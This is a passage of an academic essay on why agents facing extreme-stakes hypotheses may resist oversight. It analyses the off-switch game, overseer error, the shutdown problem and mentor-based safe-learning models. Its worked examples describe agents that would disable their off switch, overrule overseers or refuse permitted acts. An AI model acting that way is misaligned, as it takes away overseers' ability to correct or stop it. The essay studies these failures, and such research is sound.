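Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about utility gives a robot a reason to accept oversight. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the gain from deferring grows with its uncertainty. This relationship doesn't hold for extreme-stakes hypotheses. In the running example, U has a mean of about 10⁹ and a standard deviation of about 10¹². If U were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, deferring to a perfect overseer would gain the agent about 400 billion units. In the running example and the mirror case, deferring gains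 it only about 1 unit, the same as the value of perfect information.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

A gain of 1 unit leaves very little room for error. Let G be the expected value of max(U, 0), which counts only the possible gains from acting, and let L be the expected value of max(−U, 0), which counts only the possible losses. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whatever U is. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL, while acting is worth G − L and refraining is worth 0. A little algebra shows that deferring beats both only if

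ε < min(G, L) / (G + L).

| Decision | Expected gains, G | Expected losses, L | Error rate above which deferring doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, utility from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel, utility from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Running example | 10⁹ | 1 | One in a billion |
| Mirror case | 1 | 10⁹ | One in a billion |

In the running example, the overseer's more serious mistake is stopping the agent when the hypothesis is true. If the overseer did this one time in a thousand, deferring would lose the agent about a million units in expectation, and the agent would give up almost that much to disable the off switch. Letting the agent act when the hypothesis is false loses only 1 unit.

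Deferring to an overseer can be worse than having none, because an agent that has agreed to obey can't ignore the verdict. A test with the same error rate as the overseer would merely be worthless, since the agent could ignore its result.

This agent is 99.9999% sure that the overseer would be right to stop it, and it still has reason not to let her. Overconfidence, which people often imagine is why an agent resists being stopped, therefore doesn't explain this case.

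In the opposite case, the agent is easy to stop but won't act. Suppose the overseer would wrongly approve a catastrophic act one time in a thousand. Her approval then lowers the influence of the catastrophe from 10⁹ to about 10⁶ units, which still far outweighs the ordinary benefit of 1 unit, so the agent refuses to act even with permission. In the off-switch game, where deferring commits it to act if she approves, it would switch itself off rather than defer.

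Human error may be less of a problem if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a "noisily rational" overseer, who allows the act with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/b)),

where b measures how careless she is. With b at 1,000 units, she would stop only about half of the false cases in the running example, since a loss of 1 unit hardly matters to her. But she would practically never stop a true one, so deferring would gain the agent about half a unit.

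That result assumes she knows U. In Bostrom's story, a friend watching over Pascal's shoulder would have had no better idea than Pascal whether the mugger had magic powers. Taking more care when the stakes are higher prevents slips, but it can't give an overseer knowledge that nobody has.

Later papers have extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) confirms that a robot has less incentive to defer to an irrational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the human each know things the other doesn't, a robot helping even a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to avoid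 being switched off.

Extreme-stakes hypotheses make such cases easy to construct. Suppose the agent assigns the hypothesis a probability of one in a million, based on evidence the overseer hasn't seen, and she assigns it 10⁻¹⁶. By her calculation, acting has an expected gain of 0.1 units against a loss of 1, so she will stop the agent whether or not the hypothesis is true. The agent therefore learns nothing from her verdict, and by its own estimate, obeying her means giving up an expected billion units.

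### Neth's objections and some replies

Neth argues that the original result depends on three assumptions: that the robot maximises expected utility, that it is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and that it has perfect access to the overseer's preferences. Robots that don't maximise expected utility may refuse free evidence, as cautious agents like Buchak's sometimes do.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. A robot is also a physical system that can malfunction, and a sophisticated one would presumably know this. Neth has shown in other work that any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. In the running example, an agent with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading a go-ahead as an order to stop should avoid hearing even a perfect overseer's verdict.

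Neth illustrates the remaining assumption with the second hotel in the table, which the robot is 90% confident Alice would like. Her answer may be misleading because she mumbles, lies or deceives herself about what she wants. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better to book without asking. At a rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40 units. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem therefore still holds, but it guarantees only that the robot will listen to Alice, not that it will obey her.

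One reply is that a robot *should* overrule someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts that this is rational given the robot's prior, but points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from having to get the prior right. If the prior is strange, overruling people can go very badly. The objection seems even stronger for extreme-stakes hypotheses, since the agent's willingness to defer depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the prior in the running example were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the agent would defer to an overseer who was wrong almost one time in a thousand.

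Another reply is that robots might fail to defer only very rarely. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley implies that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad replies that people who ask an agent to shut down, especially urgently, probably have a reason, so the request should make the agent more confident that carrying on would be catastrophic. He compares the agent to his dog, which drops what it finds on a walk when he asks, even though it would rather eat it.

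This could work in the running example. Suppose the agent also assigns a probability of 10⁻⁹ to acting causing a loss of 10¹⁵ units. That possibility has an influence of a million units, too little to stop the agent. If an urgent request is a thousand times more likely when such a catastrophe is coming, hearing one raises the influence to about a billion, enough to cancel the promised gain. So the overseer might stop the agent by saying "stop, or something terrible will happen", even if saying "the promise is false" would fail.

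But this depends on the agent's prior. If it had started with a probability of 10⁻¹² for the catastrophe, it would still be determined to act after the same request. Thorstad does shift part of the burden of proof to those who expect agents to ignore emphatic warnings. They need to explain why the agents would be so badly informed about human preferences, or so indifferent to them. However, extreme stakes could lead an agent to ignore such warnings even if it understood human preferences and cared about them.

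### How much a verdict can prove

When the overseer's verdict is only advice, the agent can treat it like any other imperfect test. An overseer who wrongly stops one true case in a thousand can provide a Bayes factor of at most 1,000 against the hypothesis, far too small to change the agent's decision in the running example. An overseer who rejects every mugger's claim without examining it provides a factor of 1, no matter how often she is right.

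Asking again seems like an obvious way to get more evidence. If each verdict were an independent judgement with the same error rate, three of them would give a factor of a billion. But one person's verdicts are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the overseer has a blind spot about this kind of hypothesis and will reject it every time, and that otherwise she errs independently one time in a thousand. If she always stops false cases, n orders to stop give a Bayes factor of

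1 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001ⁿ).

This is about 900 after one verdict, 9,900 after two, and just under 10,000 after three. Further verdicts add almost nothing, and the influence never falls below 100,000 units. The agent faced the same limit with a detector that might be broken.

Consulting several people helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Three experts who have read the same faulty report will all repeat its error. An overseer can help more by giving reasons the agent can check for itself. If she points out that the hypothesis predicts a signal nobody has seen, the agent can look for the signal, and the strength of that evidence no longer depends on how reliable she is.

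### Traps and mentors

A mentor who demonstrates a safe act can help the agent learn without making a fatal mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why some help of this kind is necessary. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round, while taking action *b* even once reduces the reward to 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Without help, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out, so no algorithm does well in both.

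Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume neither. In each round of their model, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all T rounds is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees its payoffs, since in real life we observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

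The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds. This is much more demanding than the usual goal of making the average error per round approach zero. For example, an agent whose risk in each round is 1/√T meets the usual goal. But when T is 10,000, its risk is 1% per round, and its chance of surviving every round is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

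To learn from the mentor, the agent must apply her advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor would do in another situation x′, its payoff differs from what the mentor's own choice in x would earn by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case expected regret goes to 1 if the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. In some environments, catastrophe is then almost certain for the agent, although the mentor would be perfectly safe.

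Their proof divides the possible situations, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from the other sections. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, and the danger falls to zero at the section's edges, as local generalization requires. But the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked, and the small risks add up. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, a wrong guess carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, and the agent's chance of surviving is at best about 1 in 77,000.

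The positive theorem requires the mentor to be more predictable. The agent must know a class of policies that includes hers, and the class must be simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. This means it must have a finite *Littlestone dimension* or a finite *VC dimension*, which both measure how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not cluster too heavily in any small region. The environments in the negative proof break these conditions because the mentor's behaviour becomes more complicated without limit as T grows.

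Under the conditions, a fairly simple strategy works. The agent gives each policy in the class a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually follows a policy chosen at random according to these weights. It asks for help at random in a small fraction of rounds, and also whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the action it is considering in a situation close enough to its own. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the danger of each one.

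If n numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For T = 1,000,000 rounds and n = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.01 and the agent asks in 10% of rounds. For n = 10, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks in 72% of rounds. So the guarantee is of little practical use for complicated situations unless the agent has an extremely long time to learn.

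Local generalization also excludes some extreme-stakes hypotheses in advance, such as the hypothesis that a familiar act will become deadly on a particular date. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defends the assumption by pointing out that similarity depends on how we describe situations. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a good description would not treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. The agent needs only to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation. That is a fair answer for known kinds of danger, but the agent cannot distinguish a date on which the laws of physics will change from any other date until it arrives.

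### High reward in an irreversible world

An agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also requires it to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent's actions now affect which situations it meets later, some changes are permanent, there can be infinitely many situations, and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but then follows her own path. An agent that falls into a trap therefore can't count as successful just because it acts as well as possible from there.

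Under the same kinds of assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per round and the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero. The proof reuses the guarantee about catastrophes. Since the agent never sees its payoffs, that guarantee holds for every payoff function compatible with local generalization, so they can choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving from one situation to another. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on these payoffs ends up in much the same situations as the mentor, where it can earn similar rewards.

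Average regret again falls slowly when situations are complicated. It shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds when n = 1 and about 4 million times as many when n = 10.

### Bayesian agents that ask for help

Two earlier models use a prior over possible worlds instead of a measure of similarity. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and an advisor. Under each hypothesis, the advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some minimum probability of choosing the best long-term action. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe; if not, the agent usually lets the advisor decide and uses her choice to help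 eliminate hypotheses.

The agent can learn from the advisor's actions what is safe, and so can learn to outperform her. As it becomes more patient, its regret relative to the best possible policy approaches zero, even if the advisor usually acts far from optimally. If the agent discounts each successive round by a factor of γ, and values are scaled so that the highest possible is 1, the regret shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4).

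But the agent also permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, a form of Nicolausian discounting that lets it take what Kosoy calls "calculated risks". The threshold falls at the same rate as the regret. Ignoring constants, an agent that discounts future rewards by one part in 100 million per round therefore discards hypotheses with a probability below about 1%. To keep considering a one-in-a-million hypothesis, it would have to discount by less than one part in 10²⁴ per round.

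*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent cautious instead. The agent keeps just enough of its most probable world models to cover a fixed share of the posterior probability, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. The agent asks its mentor for help when she might do much better than this worst case, or when every policy has a worst case of zero. In the long run its policy is at least as good as hers, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

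Suppose the agent leaves out a share s of its posterior. Take any event that has never happened, and a model that matches the true world except that all rewards are zero once the event occurs. If the model's prior probability is w, the chance that the agent will ever be the first to cause the event, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

s / w.

The theorem requires the event to be reasonably easy to compute, but nobody has to describe it to the agent. Until the event happens, a model in which it leads to zero rewards predicts the same observations as the true model, so evidence can't separate them. Any model with a posterior above s stays on the agent's list, and while this one is there, the agent avoids causing the event because it might bring zero rewards.

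The agent doesn't multiply probabilities by payoffs when deciding which models to consider. A mugger who promises riches can't persuade it to pay, because it always considers the possibility that he is lying, which makes paying him the worse choice. A threat can influence the agent if the threat's probability is above s. To be 99.9% sure that the agent won't cause a catastrophe when the model that warns of it has a prior of one in a million, we would need to set s to one in a billion. But then every other threat with a probability above one in a billion can also restrict what the agent does, until the mentor shows that the forbidden act is harmless.

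### Assumptions in place of trial and error

| Model | How the agent judges unfamiliar acts | Assumption about the mentor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | Worst case among probable models, with the truth on the full list | Her policy is on a countable list | At least the mentor's reward in the long run |
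| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Similarity to familiar situations | Her policy belongs to a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's chance of survival |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Similarity to familiar situations | Her policy belongs to a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's average reward |

In each model, the agent avoids dangerous experiments by relying on knowledge that someone else already has. This works well for surgery or driving, where people have long experience of what goes wrong. It helps much less with a hypothesis about something nobody has done. For example, a physicist can offer arguments about whether a new collider might destroy the Earth, but she can't demonstrate a safe run without taking the risk.

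All four models also assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which caps the loss from any one mistake, much as bounded utility does. Rescaling doesn't remove the assumption, because an agent that can lose 10¹⁵ units must reduce its regret on the 0-to-1 scale to 10⁻¹⁵ to bring its expected loss down to 1 unit. In the 2024 model with n = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that would take about 10⁴⁵ rounds and 3 × 10³⁷ questions to the mentor.

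*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops both the mentor and the bound on payoffs. The agent has a baseline policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows that policy or does nothing. It follows the policy only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means staying close to what it knows. The method instead requires a limit on how quickly payoffs can change between similar situations, and it requires doing nothing to be safe. Doing nothing is safe in the mirror case, where the agent gives up 1 unit by abstaining, but in the running example, an agent that takes the promise seriously regards doing nothing as a loss of a billion units.
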